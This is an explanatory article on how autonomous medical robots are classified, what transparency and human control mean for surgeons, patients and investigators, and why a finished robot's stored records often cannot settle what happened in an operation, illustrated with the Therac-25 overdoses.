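# Transparency and human control in autonomous medical robots, and why finished systems are hard to audit

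## What is an autonomous medical robot, and how autonomous are the ones in use?

A medical robot is a powered, programmable machine that acts physically on or near a patient for a clinical purpose. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) sorts healthcare robots into surgical robots, assistive robots (such as powered exoskeletons) and service robots that do hospital chores such as disinfection. Surgical robots date back to the mid-1980s. The first one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale, in 1993, was AESOP, a system for positioning an endoscope.

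The International Organization for Standardization defines autonomy as a robot's ability to carry out specific tasks without human intervention, based on its current state and sensor readings. Because the definition applies to specific tasks, a robot can be autonomous for a single cut in a long operation and controlled by a surgeon for the rest. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Most of the autonomy in today's surgical robots is ordinary closed-loop control, in which software measures the result of a movement and corrects the next one.

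### Three ways to divide the work

In *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, Yip and Das (2017) describe three working arrangements between surgeon and robot. They also describe a fourth, full autonomy, but found no example of it.

In direct control, also called teleoperation, the surgeon moves the instruments through the robot. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and moves hand controls while watching a camera feed, and the robot's arms beside the patient follow. Software works out which joint movements will carry the tool where the surgeon wants it, and it can filter out hand tremor, but the robot doesn't start any movements on its own.

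In shared control, the surgeon and the robot both contribute to the same motion. The Steady Hand robot, which Johns Hopkins University developed for work as fine as retinal surgery, lets the surgeon guide the instrument and pushes back in proportion to the force at the tool's tip. In the Mako system for orthopaedic surgery, the software stores the boundaries of the bone to be cut. The surgeon moves the cutting tool freely inside them, and the robot's arm resists when the tool reaches the edge. Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture.

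Under supervised autonomy, the robot executes a plan that a surgeon approved. With ROBODOC, a robot for knee replacement, the surgical team first puts titanium locator pins into the patient's leg and takes a CT scan. The software computes a cutting path from the scan and the pins, and the surgeon checks it. The robot then mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches. Yip and Das report that in clinical trials, the surfaces ROBODOC cut were smoother and closer to the plan than those cut by hand. CyberKnife, which treats tumours with beams of radiation, works similarly. The surgeon marks the target on a scan and adjusts the plan that the software generates. The machine then delivers the dose, using periodic X-ray images to correct for the patient's movement.

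Orthopaedics adopted autonomous robots early because bone is stiff, so a plan made from an earlier scan still fits during surgery, whereas soft tissue shifts and deforms as soon as someone touches it.

An outsider who inspects a surgical robot's arm learns rather little about who was steering it, because the hardware alone does not determine that. Yip and Das point out that the da Vinci is technically capable of autonomous motion but had no approval for it. They also see little technical reason why a surgeon has to hold Mako's tool. They attribute this more to how much of the procedure the FDA judged safe to hand to a computer during approval.

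### The levels of autonomy

The most widely used scale of autonomy for medical robots comes from *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017). They noted that self-driving cars had an agreed scale of automation while medical robots had none, and proposed six levels as "one possible framework". They illustrated the levels mostly with types of machine. In the table below, the named devices for Levels 0 and 1 come from Yip and Das, and those for Levels 2 and 3 come from a review by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

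| Level | Who or what decides | Who or what acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot guiding or resisting | Mako |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon chooses the task and where to do it | Robot, while the surgeon monitors | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Software proposes a strategy; surgeon selects or approves it | Robot | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
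| 4, high autonomy | Software makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Robot | None in clinical use; the laboratory prototype SRT-H comes nearest |
| 5, full autonomy | Software | Robot | None |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most to anyone who later wants to reconstruct an operation. Up to Level 1, the surgeon has continuous control and so directs every movement. From Level 2, the surgeon's control is discrete. In Yang and colleagues' suturing example, the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot then sews by itself unless the surgeon intervenes.

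Level 4 is less clearly defined. Yang and colleagues compare it to a robotic resident who operates under an attending surgeon. In Lee and colleagues' adaptation of the scale for surgery, the surgeon still has to approve the plan at Level 4, but the robot picks the best plan itself, makes minor changes during the operation and must be able to finish even if the surgeon never steps in. Whether SRT-H belongs at Level 4 is a matter of judgement, since it has only removed gallbladders from tissue outside a living body.

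The numbers are also less settled than the table suggests. The da Vinci, a teleoperated robot, gets a different level on each of three scales. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0. Lee and colleagues use Level 0 for surgery without any robot, so they put teleoperation at Level 1. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) matches remote-controlled systems to Level 2 and names the da Vinci as a typical one, which seems inconsistent with its description of such systems as having no autonomous elements. A bare "Level 2" in a brochure or a court filing therefore means little without the name of the scale.

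A robot's level of autonomy does not measure how dangerous it is. A robot that mills a femur is at Level 3, but Yang and colleagues also give that level to an active leg prosthesis that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure.

### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Lee and colleagues set out to grade every surgical robot that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded all records since January 2015 from two FDA databases. One holds 510(k) clearances, which require the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The other holds De Novo decisions, for devices with no such predecessor. They also searched the FDA's device identification database by keyword. They collected all the data in March 2023 and repeated the process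 in December.

The search produced 37,981 records after duplicates were removed. One researcher screened them by hand, read 6,445 full documents and compared the relevant ones with manufacturers' websites. Older and newer generations of a company's robot counted as one. To qualify, a machine needed a computer-controlled mechanism that positions or manipulates an invasive instrument. Each robot was graded by its most autonomous function.

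The search turned up 49 surgical robots:

| Level (Lee and colleagues' scale) | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

Because of the shifted scale, the 42 robots at Level 1 include teleoperated machines that Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0. The definition also excludes radiotherapy robots because they make no incision, so the count omits CyberKnife, one of the more automated machines in hospitals. The count is therefore somewhat less informative about medical robots in general than about robots that cut.

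The three robots at Level 3 do narrow jobs. TSolution One mills bone, iSR'obot Mona Lisa plans prostate biopsies and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant. At Level 2, AquaBeam removes tissue automatically once the treatment map is complete, but some other robots at that level automate less. The listed features of Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery, include automated camera control, and CorPath GRX, which helps cardiologists steer instruments through blood vessels, has a set of automated movements alongside its joystick.

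Lee and colleagues' list of devices gives little support for the trend toward greater autonomy that they see in their data. Two of the three Level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015, so the highest level had not risen in eight years. Of the 34 robots first cleared since 2015, four (12%) are above Level 1, compared with three of the 15 older ones (20%). This comparison is weak because the numbers are tiny and the older group contains only robots whose makers returned for further clearances. The number of robots did grow, but most of the new ones were at Level 1.

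Two other findings are relevant to what an outsider can check. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data, although six of the seven above Level 1 did. Makers had reported machine-learning features to the FDA for two robots, but Lee and colleagues found three more whose product websites described such features and whose FDA summaries did not mention them. The researchers did not investigate why.

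### The picture in late 2026

Surgeons still operate most of the newly cleared systems. In February, Medtronic (2026) announced the first commercial US operation with its newly cleared Hugo system, a prostate removal at Cleveland Clinic. Hugo is a robotic-assisted system, meaning the surgeon does the operating. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance in September for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces. Intuitive says the da Vinci 5 has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier model, but a surgeon at a console still controls the camera and the instruments.

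The strongest claims of autonomy in patients come from knee surgery. Monogram Technologies, which Zimmer Biomet agreed to buy in 2025, makes mBôs, a robot that saws the bone for a knee implant. Zimmer Biomet (2025) describes the version the FDA cleared in March 2025 as semi-autonomous and expects to sell it with its own implants from early 2027. A further version is in trials. According to MedTech Dive, Monogram claims to have completed the first fully autonomous saw-based robotic knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, in a study of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. MedTech Dive later reported that Zimmer's chief executive had told investors to expect this version to launch in late 2027 or early 2028.

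The "fully autonomous" robot here is nowhere near Level 5. Zimmer Biomet (2025) itself calls the trial version "surgeon-guided fully autonomous", and Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* mentions that a foot pedal operates the cutting. That sounds like Level 2 or 3, roughly where ROBODOC's successors already were. The qualifier "saw-based" fits this reading, since ROBODOC had been milling bone without a hand on the tool for years. The trial may well show that the robot does its job well, but it would not show that the job no longer needs a surgeon.

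The word "humanoid" can also cause confusion, because it describes a robot's layout and implies no particular level of autonomy. In June, LEM Surgical obtained a second FDA clearance for Dynamis, a spine robot that it calls humanoid because its arms sit on one cart like those of an upper body (LEM Surgical, 2026). One arm steadies and tracks a vertebra while the other carries out the intervention. In July 2026, surgeons operated on pigs through humanoid robots, but they did so by teleoperation, which is Level 0. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists the joining of pig intestine by the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) as autonomous surgery, so STAR's demonstration is evidence about autonomy and the teleoperated one is not.

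The evidence for autonomous soft-tissue surgery is still preclinical. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes the field as at an early stage, with advanced demonstrations only in animals and in tissue outside the body. In patients, robots act by themselves in a few clearly limited tasks, following a clinician's plans or commands.

### What is left for the surgeon

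Yang and colleagues write that human oversight decreases as robots perceive, decide and act more on their own. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues object to this wording because it suggests that surgery will eventually do without people. In their account, the surgeon shifts from performing the operation to overseeing it, so oversight increases at higher levels of autonomy. The robot also depends on people to choose the strategy, set the process parameters, position the patient correctly relative to the robot and keep the patient stable. If a patient's leg is badly positioned, a milling robot will cut in the wrong place even if its plan is perfect.

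Drawing on older human-factors research, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The robotic PIANO* that automation redistributes the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. When it takes a task from one person, it often leaves another person to monitor that task. Marano and colleagues want teams to decide in advance who may start an automated function, veto it, take over from it and rescue the patient if it fails. In their view, even a technically capable function is unsafe while it is unclear who has the right to override it.

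Yang and colleagues hold that at Levels 1 to 4 of their original scale the physician is still in control "to a significant extent", with the robot essentially doing what the physician commands. That is easy to accept for Mako but much harder for Level 4, where by their own definition the robot makes medical decisions and, they concede, may be practising medicine. Whether approving and watching amounts to control depends on what the surgeon could see, understand and stop at the time.

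It also makes an injury harder to trace. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues give two cases. In one, the robot autonomously performs the action that harms the patient, but the doctor selected the task. In the other, the doctor's own action causes the harm, but the robot chose the trajectory. In a knee replacement, the locator pins may have moved after the scan, the software may have computed a poor path that the surgeon then approved, or the leg may have slipped during milling, leaving a second or two to press stop. The robot's level of autonomy doesn't show which of these occurred, because it describes what the machine is able to do, not what happened in one operation. Finding the cause requires evidence from the operation itself. Marano and colleagues name some possible sources, including logs of the control state, transfers of control, and the time each handover took.

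## What does transparency mean for a medical robot, and who needs it?

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out what a robot is doing, what it did and why. It depends on the person as much as on the robot. In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of an elderly woman who doesn't need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. Transparency also depends on the question, since an engineer who knows every circuit in the robot may not be able to find out who pressed its stop button on a particular day.

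*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to someone to the extent that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from the person's rights, duties or practical responsibilities. The paper's example is a recruitment tool, but the definition also fits an operating theatre well. A surgeon has to know whether the robot will stop by itself if the patient's leg moves, because if it won't, she has to stop it. The patient has to know who will be cutting in order to consent.

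Clear presentation won't help if the robot never stored the information needed to answer a question. That information may also be split between two organisations. The maker knows how the software computes a cutting path, while the hospital knows who was in the room. The EU AI Act likewise divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Brännström and colleagues set aside whether the person understands the answer, because an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well. That is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what makes transparency difficult for patients.

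### Four things a person might ask about

A robot might mill bone for a knee implant along a path the surgeon has approved, cutting only while the surgeon keeps a foot on a pedal. People may want to know four different things about such a robot.

People may want to know four things about a medical robot. The first is what it is able and permitted to do, which the manual, label and approval documents cover. Ability and permission can differ, as they did for the da Vinci. The second is what the robot is doing now, including where it is on the path and whether it is cutting, paused or waiting for the surgeon. A surgeon can use this information only while there is still time to act. The third is why the robot did something. If the cutter stopped halfway, the leg may have moved, the tracking camera may have lost sight of its markers, or the surgeon's foot may have slipped off the pedal. The fourth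 is who was in control, which includes who approved the path, whose foot was on the pedal and whether anyone tried to stop the machine.

Source code provides little of the information people need about a medical robot. Brännström and colleagues describe Creel's distinction between knowing an algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion. An inspector with the milling robot's complete code could work out the conditions under which it stops, but not why it stopped on a particular day or who was in control at the time.

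A general framework can also easily leave out the question of control. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) proposes four criteria for transparent robots. People should be able to inspect the algorithms, get a clear account of the robot's functions and limits, follow its decisions in real time, and learn which ethical principles its designers built in. A robot could meet all four criteria without keeping any record of who was in control.

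### Interpretability, explainability, traceability and auditability

Writers on transparency use several related terms inconsistently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "transparency" to cover traceability, reproducibility and explainability. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) reserve "explainability" for what non-experts can access, making it one part of transparency.

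Suppose the milling robot stops and its screen reads "Stopped: leg moved". That message is an explanation, and a robot is explainable to the extent that it can give people accounts they can follow. Interpretability concerns the mechanism itself. If the robot follows a written rule, such as stopping whenever the tracker shows more than a millimetre of movement, an engineer can read the rule and predict what the robot will do. Traceability requires a record, such as timestamped tracker readings, that lets someone follow the stop back to its cause. Auditability also requires that an outsider can obtain those readings and has grounds to believe that nobody has altered them, so that the outsider can check the claim that the leg moved.

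A robot can have some of these properties without the others. If it shows the message but stores no readings, the explanation may be clear, but nobody can check it. If it stores the readings but shows no message, an expert could reconstruct the stop a month later, even though the surgeon didn't know at the time why the robot had stopped.

An explanation also has to be true. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) place more trust in explanations that come directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what it did, than in those from a separate model that imitates it. One proposed source of such a log is the ethical black box, a robot equivalent of the flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) lists answering users' "why" questions among its benefits. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest comparing two situations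 in which the system behaves differently, to check whether its explanation mentions only features that both share. If the milling robot stops in one knee, citing dense bone, but carries on in another where the bone is equally dense, density can't be the whole reason.

### The IEEE 7001 standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has tried to make transparency measurable. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues described a draft that they believed was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. Winfield, Watson and colleagues published the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001), in March 2022. ISO/IEC (2025) has since added a taxonomy of transparency information for AI systems, which also considers what different stakeholders need.

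IEEE's general principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Care robots and safety-critical systems are within scope. The draft defined an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself, so the milling robot probably qualifies, but a purely teleoperated robot may not. Information counts towards transparency if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form the recipient can understand. It can come from the designers as well as the machine, so a manual counts.

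The standard names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Every level above 0 describes a property, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened definitions for robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
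|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
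| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The 2021 draft didn't define level 5 for users, so that entry follows Winikoff and colleagues' later summary. Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels don't build on each other, so a maker can offer a simulation in place of a manual.

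For the public, level 1 requires a machine to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system. At level 3 they get a simulation model, and at higher levels they may get the source code and everything else they need to repeat the tests. The requirements for lawyers mostly concern the company, starting with certified quality management, then adding an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance processes, and finally complete audit trails at level 4.

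The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product at the time already had or could easily add, and deliberately made the higher levels more demanding. In 2021, the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Level 4 for investigators requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface would not normally expose.

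A product complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent printed manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. A proper claim includes a separate grade for each group and the evidence for each grade.

Companies can use the scales before or during design to specify what a new product must provide, which can prevent gaps that an assessment of a finished product can only report. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Its makers choose level 3 for accident investigators and go no higher because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. The scales can also be used to assess an existing product. The example is an imaginary robot teddy bear, which gets level 2 for investigators only because an earlier risk assessment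 had found that it kept no event log and recommended adding one.

### Grading the bone-milling robot

Suppose the maker of the milling robot supplies a manual and a training simulator. The planning software lets the surgeon shift the implant by a few millimetres and see the new cutting path immediately. A camera beside the cutter records each operation on video. The robot responds to pedal presses, tracker readings and motor positions but doesn't save them. The certifier received the test reports and a simulation model. The patient signed a form for "robot-assisted surgery" and assumed the surgeon would move the tool.

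| Audience | Grade | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1, 2 and arguably 4 | Manual, simulator, and planning software that answers one kind of "what if" question; nothing answers "why" |
| Certifier | 3 | Test reports and simulation model |
| Accident investigator | 1 | Video, but no log of sensor inputs, commands or outputs |
| Patient | 0 | The form does not reveal that the robot cuts by itself |

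Suppose the robot cuts too deep. The surgeon understood the machine well, and the certifier had plenty of evidence about its design. But the investigator, who can watch the cut on video, can't tell whether the surgeon's foot was still on the pedal or whether the tracker had registered a movement of the leg. Storing those signals with time stamps would let the investigator check both and raise the grade to 2, without changing what the surgeon sees.

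The patient's grade is the most debatable because patients are not one of the five groups. A person who lives with a care robot is its user, but in surgery the user is the surgeon, and the anaesthetised patient fits best among the public and bystanders. Level 1 for that group requires that people are unlikely to mistake the machine for anything other than an autonomous system. The grade is 0 because a patient who thinks the machine is a tool the surgeon controls has made that mistake. An assessor who checked only whether the machine was recognisably a robot might give a 1, but that grade would not show whether the patient knew what she had agreed to.

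The scale for lawyers also has an odd gap, because the maker could reach level 4 through good quality management and complete audit trails even if nobody could reconstruct the operation. Winfield and colleagues recognise that lawyers need the investigators' findings, but the grades are independent of each other. In practice the groups also overlap. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took the viewpoints of roles other than their own, and a surgeon who has to testify about an injury will want the same log as the investigator.

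Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, describe a similar mismatch between surgeon and patient in a fictional case. A highly autonomous robot misses a treatable tumour next to the surgical site. The surgeon knew that the robot used AI, but the patient was not told in the consultation or on the consent form. Under their HOT-Bot framework (humane, oversight, transparency), makers would disclose the AI functions on the label and in surgeons' training materials, so that surgeons can explain them to patients before the operation. They also want a robot to alert the surgeon when it is uncertain. The framework is an ethical outline by a paid adviser and an employee of Roche, and it has not been tested. It also does little for investigators, since its transparency element covers disclosure but includes no record of the operation.

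### What patients say they want to know

For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 adults between April and July 2025. All had recently had surgery, with or without a robot, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US. The video interviews typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included 32 open and 7 closed questions. The interviewer began with a short introduction to current surgical robots and to semi-autonomous ones in development. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for themes.

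Of the 50 participants, 23 reported having had robot-assisted surgery, 19 had not, and 8 (about one in six) did not know whether they had.

One closed question offered 18 types of information and asked which ones the participants would need to make an informed decision about semi-autonomous surgery. These are some of the results:

| Information | Wanted by |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used in the surgery | 98% |
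| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The surgical team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| The category of control that the robot will have | 78% |
| Whether the robot's training will use data about the patient | 76% |
| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| The limitations of the robot's capacities | 60% |
| Use of anonymous data to track the robot's safety | 44% |

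In the open questions, participants wanted to know which steps the surgeon would perform and which the robot would. They compared this to being told that a trainee will take part. They also asked about failure rates and how long the particular robot had been in service, since they did not want to be among its first patients. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present. Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14% were if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability.

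The percentages probably overstate how much each item matters, because ticking another box on a ready-made list is easy. The ranking is more informative, and it suggests that patients care more about a plain account of what the robot will do than about its level of autonomy. A level would be hard to interpret anyway, because the published scales disagree. The sample came from one hospital, and the researchers contacted 572 people to get it. The questions were about the decision to have surgery, so the study shows little about what patients want to know after something goes wrong.

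A panel in Geneva also gave priority to human control, though for clinical AI software rather than robots. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six workshops with health professionals, patients, students and hospital staff. Human review of automated decisions ranked as the most critical transparency indicator, chosen by 84% of participants. Participants required more transparency as the perceived risk rose, from tools that only inform to tools that recommend treatment. The panel was small and self-selected, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their method.

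### When more information does harm

More information is not always better. A surgeon watching a cutter has little time to react, and every extra message on the screen competes for her attention. Explanations can also make people trust a machine too much. Bjelogrlic and colleagues review studies in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance on AI and sometimes increased it. Explanations helped when they made checking the output easier than blindly accepting it. Winfield and colleagues also warn that transparency may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Little of this evidence comes from surgeons working with robots, but they are probably susceptible too.

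Patients can come away with false beliefs too. Farooq and Iqbal warn that simplified accounts of complex systems may create misplaced confidence. In the Vanderbilt interviews, a few patients wrongly believed that a robot would make the operation faster. The researchers' introduction had presented several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, and these patients seem to have remembered speed as one of them, so the introduction may have contributed to the error.

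Grading transparency separately for each audience partly addresses this objection. The investigator's log can become far more detailed without adding messages to the surgeon's screen or motor positions to the patient's consent form. The standard also doesn't require the highest level for every audience. Winfield and colleagues want an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice of level, and they see value in stating why a product doesn't need a higher one. For example, a maker could have the milling robot record its reasons continuously but show them to the surgeon only when it has stopped.

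The reply is weaker for patients, because a grade shows that someone provided a certain kind of information but not whether the patient understood it. The surgeon could check by asking the patient before the operation who will do the cutting.

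## Why is a finished robot hard to audit?

An auditor checking a claim about a robot's past behaviour depends heavily on what the robot stored at the time. That record settles a question if and only if the answer is the same for every course of events that would have left exactly the same record.

Let R(h) be the record that a course of events h would leave, and let Q(h) be the answer to the question in that case. A record r settles the question only if Q(h) is the same for every possible h with R(h) = r. If it isn't, better analysis of r doesn't help, because the analysis would give the same result for every such h.

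Other knowledge helps by ruling out some possible courses of events. If a robot's wiring prevents the cutter from turning unless someone presses the pedal, then a record of the cutter turning also shows that someone pressed the pedal. The test is also stricter than a civil court's, which is usually only which account is more likely, so a record that leaves a question open can still be good evidence.

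### A tool path and an approval flag

Suppose the bone-milling robot stores the cutter's path and a flag that reads "approved" for each operation. It doesn't store the other paths the planning software considered or what the screen showed the surgeon.

| Question | Settled? | Different events that would leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the arm move the cutter? | Yes, as far as the arm's sensors are accurate | |
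| Did the software register an approval? | Yes | |
| Did the cutter remove the right bone? | No | The leg stayed still, or it slipped by three millimetres |
| Who approved the path? | No | The surgeon pressed the button, or an assistant did |
| Did the surgeon approve this particular path? | No | She approved it, or she approved an earlier one and the software kept the flag after recalculating |
| Was a safer path available? | No | No other path would have worked, or the software rejected a safer one because it took longer |
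| Did the robot warn the surgeon? | No | The screen showed a warning about the scan, or it showed nothing |
| Did anyone try to stop the robot? | No | Nobody touched the stop button, or someone pressed it and the signal never reached the controller |

The only two answers in the record tend to favour the maker. They show that the arm followed a certain path and that the software had an approval, which makes it look as though the surgeon was in control. Although everything in the file is true, a surgeon who saw no warning and approved a different path would have trouble proving it.

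If the hospital kept the CT scan and the maker kept the planning software, an engineer might still be able to answer one of the open questions by running the software again to see which paths it rejects, but nobody can do the same for the stop button.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known early case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software.

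The Therac-25's software positioned the equipment and controlled the beam while an operator supervised from outside the treatment room. Few people would call the machine a robot, but this arrangement made finding out what happened much the same problem as it is with one. A turntable moved different accessories into the path of the beam. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam. For X-ray treatment, a beam current about 100 times stronger struck a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. With the wrong accessories in place, a strong beam could deliver a massive overdose to a small area of the body in under a second. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to prevent this, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

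In the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, a woman felt intense heat during treatment and later developed a radiation burn. The machine's printout feature was off, so there was no hard copy of the treatment data. The hospital physicist asked AECL's engineers whether the beam could have come on without spreading, and they said it couldn't. The physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200.

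Seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator told it to proceed, which was normal practice, and it kept stopping the same way until it shut down. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part and claimed the hazard had fallen by at least five orders of magnitude. It also told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely, because the accident resembled a later one that investigators traced to software.

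Hamilton clearly fails the same-record test, because a switch that failed for a moment and a program that misread a working switch would have left the same evidence. Leveson and Turner make the general point that without a stored record of a machine's internal state, investigators can't tell whether a sensor gave wrong information, the software gave a wrong command, or a motor or other actuator malfunctioned on its own.

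In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. Slotted trays in the machine could have produced the stripes, but by the time the staff recognised the reaction as abnormal, the hospital had discarded the trays. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. Three weeks later it happened again while the same operator was treating another patient, and this time she remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electron and quickly confirmed the remaining entries. She and the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the sequence until they could produce the error.

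The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction if the operator finished it within that time. One part of the program then kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

Even after this discovery, nobody could determine the exact doses. Several clinics simulated the fault and got very different results, because the software set different initial pulse rates on different machines.

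At a meeting in March 1987, hospitals that used the Therac-25 asked AECL for a printed audit trail to help them diagnose faults. AECL's representative answered that the computer didn't have enough memory. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should design software from the beginning to provide information about errors, for example through audit trails.

Limited memory is now a much weaker excuse for not keeping an audit trail. Looking back 30 years later in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that audit trails have become common and that the harder problem is making sense of all the data. She is mostly concerned with spotting danger before an accident, but even a huge log can still lack the signal an investigator needs afterwards.

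### What stands in the way later

Nobody can recover a signal that the robot never stored. A controller reads its sensors many times a second and normally overwrites each reading with the next. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article about automated decisions such as visa lotteries, points out that a log contains an event only if someone programmed the system to record it. The entry also needs enough detail for later analysis, so the programmer has to anticipate what an investigator will ask.

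No one can run the operation again either. Engineers can feed stored inputs back into the software, but some of the inputs came from the patient's movement, breathing or unusually hard bone, and the milled bone is gone. Software can also behave differently on a second run for reasons unrelated to the patient. Kroll and colleagues give the example of programs that use the time of day to start a sequence of random numbers, whose output is impossible to reproduce unless the program treats the time as an explicit input. A surgical planner that tries random candidate paths could have the same problem.

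A rerun also requires the right version of the software. If the hospital installs an update on Monday, the program that operated on Friday is no longer on the robot. The maker will probably have an archived copy, so the problem is often getting access to it. An investigator also needs the right versions of the supporting software. According to Kroll and colleagues, the same line of code can do radically different things depending on the version of a single piece of supporting software.

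Several modules, sometimes from different suppliers, may contribute to one movement of the robot. The tracking camera, the planner and the arm's controller might each keep a log with its own clock. If the clocks differ by half a second, the logs may not show whether the leg moved before or after the cutter went off course. Each log can also look normal even when the combination of settings is dangerous. In the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, the X-ray beam settings and the electron position of the turntable were each legitimate, but together they were lethal. Even the manufacturer may not know everything the machine contains. The quality assurance manager at AECL, which made the Therac-25, was apparently unaware until after an accident that it contained some Therac-20 routines.

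An outsider may also have the data without being able to interpret it. During the Tyler overdoses, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the side of the machine explained as a "dose input 2" error. The hospital had no document explaining that term. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low, so even someone who knew the definition could not tell from the message whether a patient had received an overdose or an underdose.

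Proprietary formats are perhaps the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since a maker can document the fields of a log without publishing its source code. AECL refused to give hospitals the source code, but a proper explanation of the error messages would have been more useful to the operator in Tyler. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of the argument Kroll and colleagues made under the same title, similarly argues that overseers can hold a system to account even when parts of it stay secret, if they work out carefully what they need to know.

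### Adding a recorder to an approved robot

Adding a recorder to a robot that stores too little data changes the design of an approved medical device, and that change may need its own assessment.

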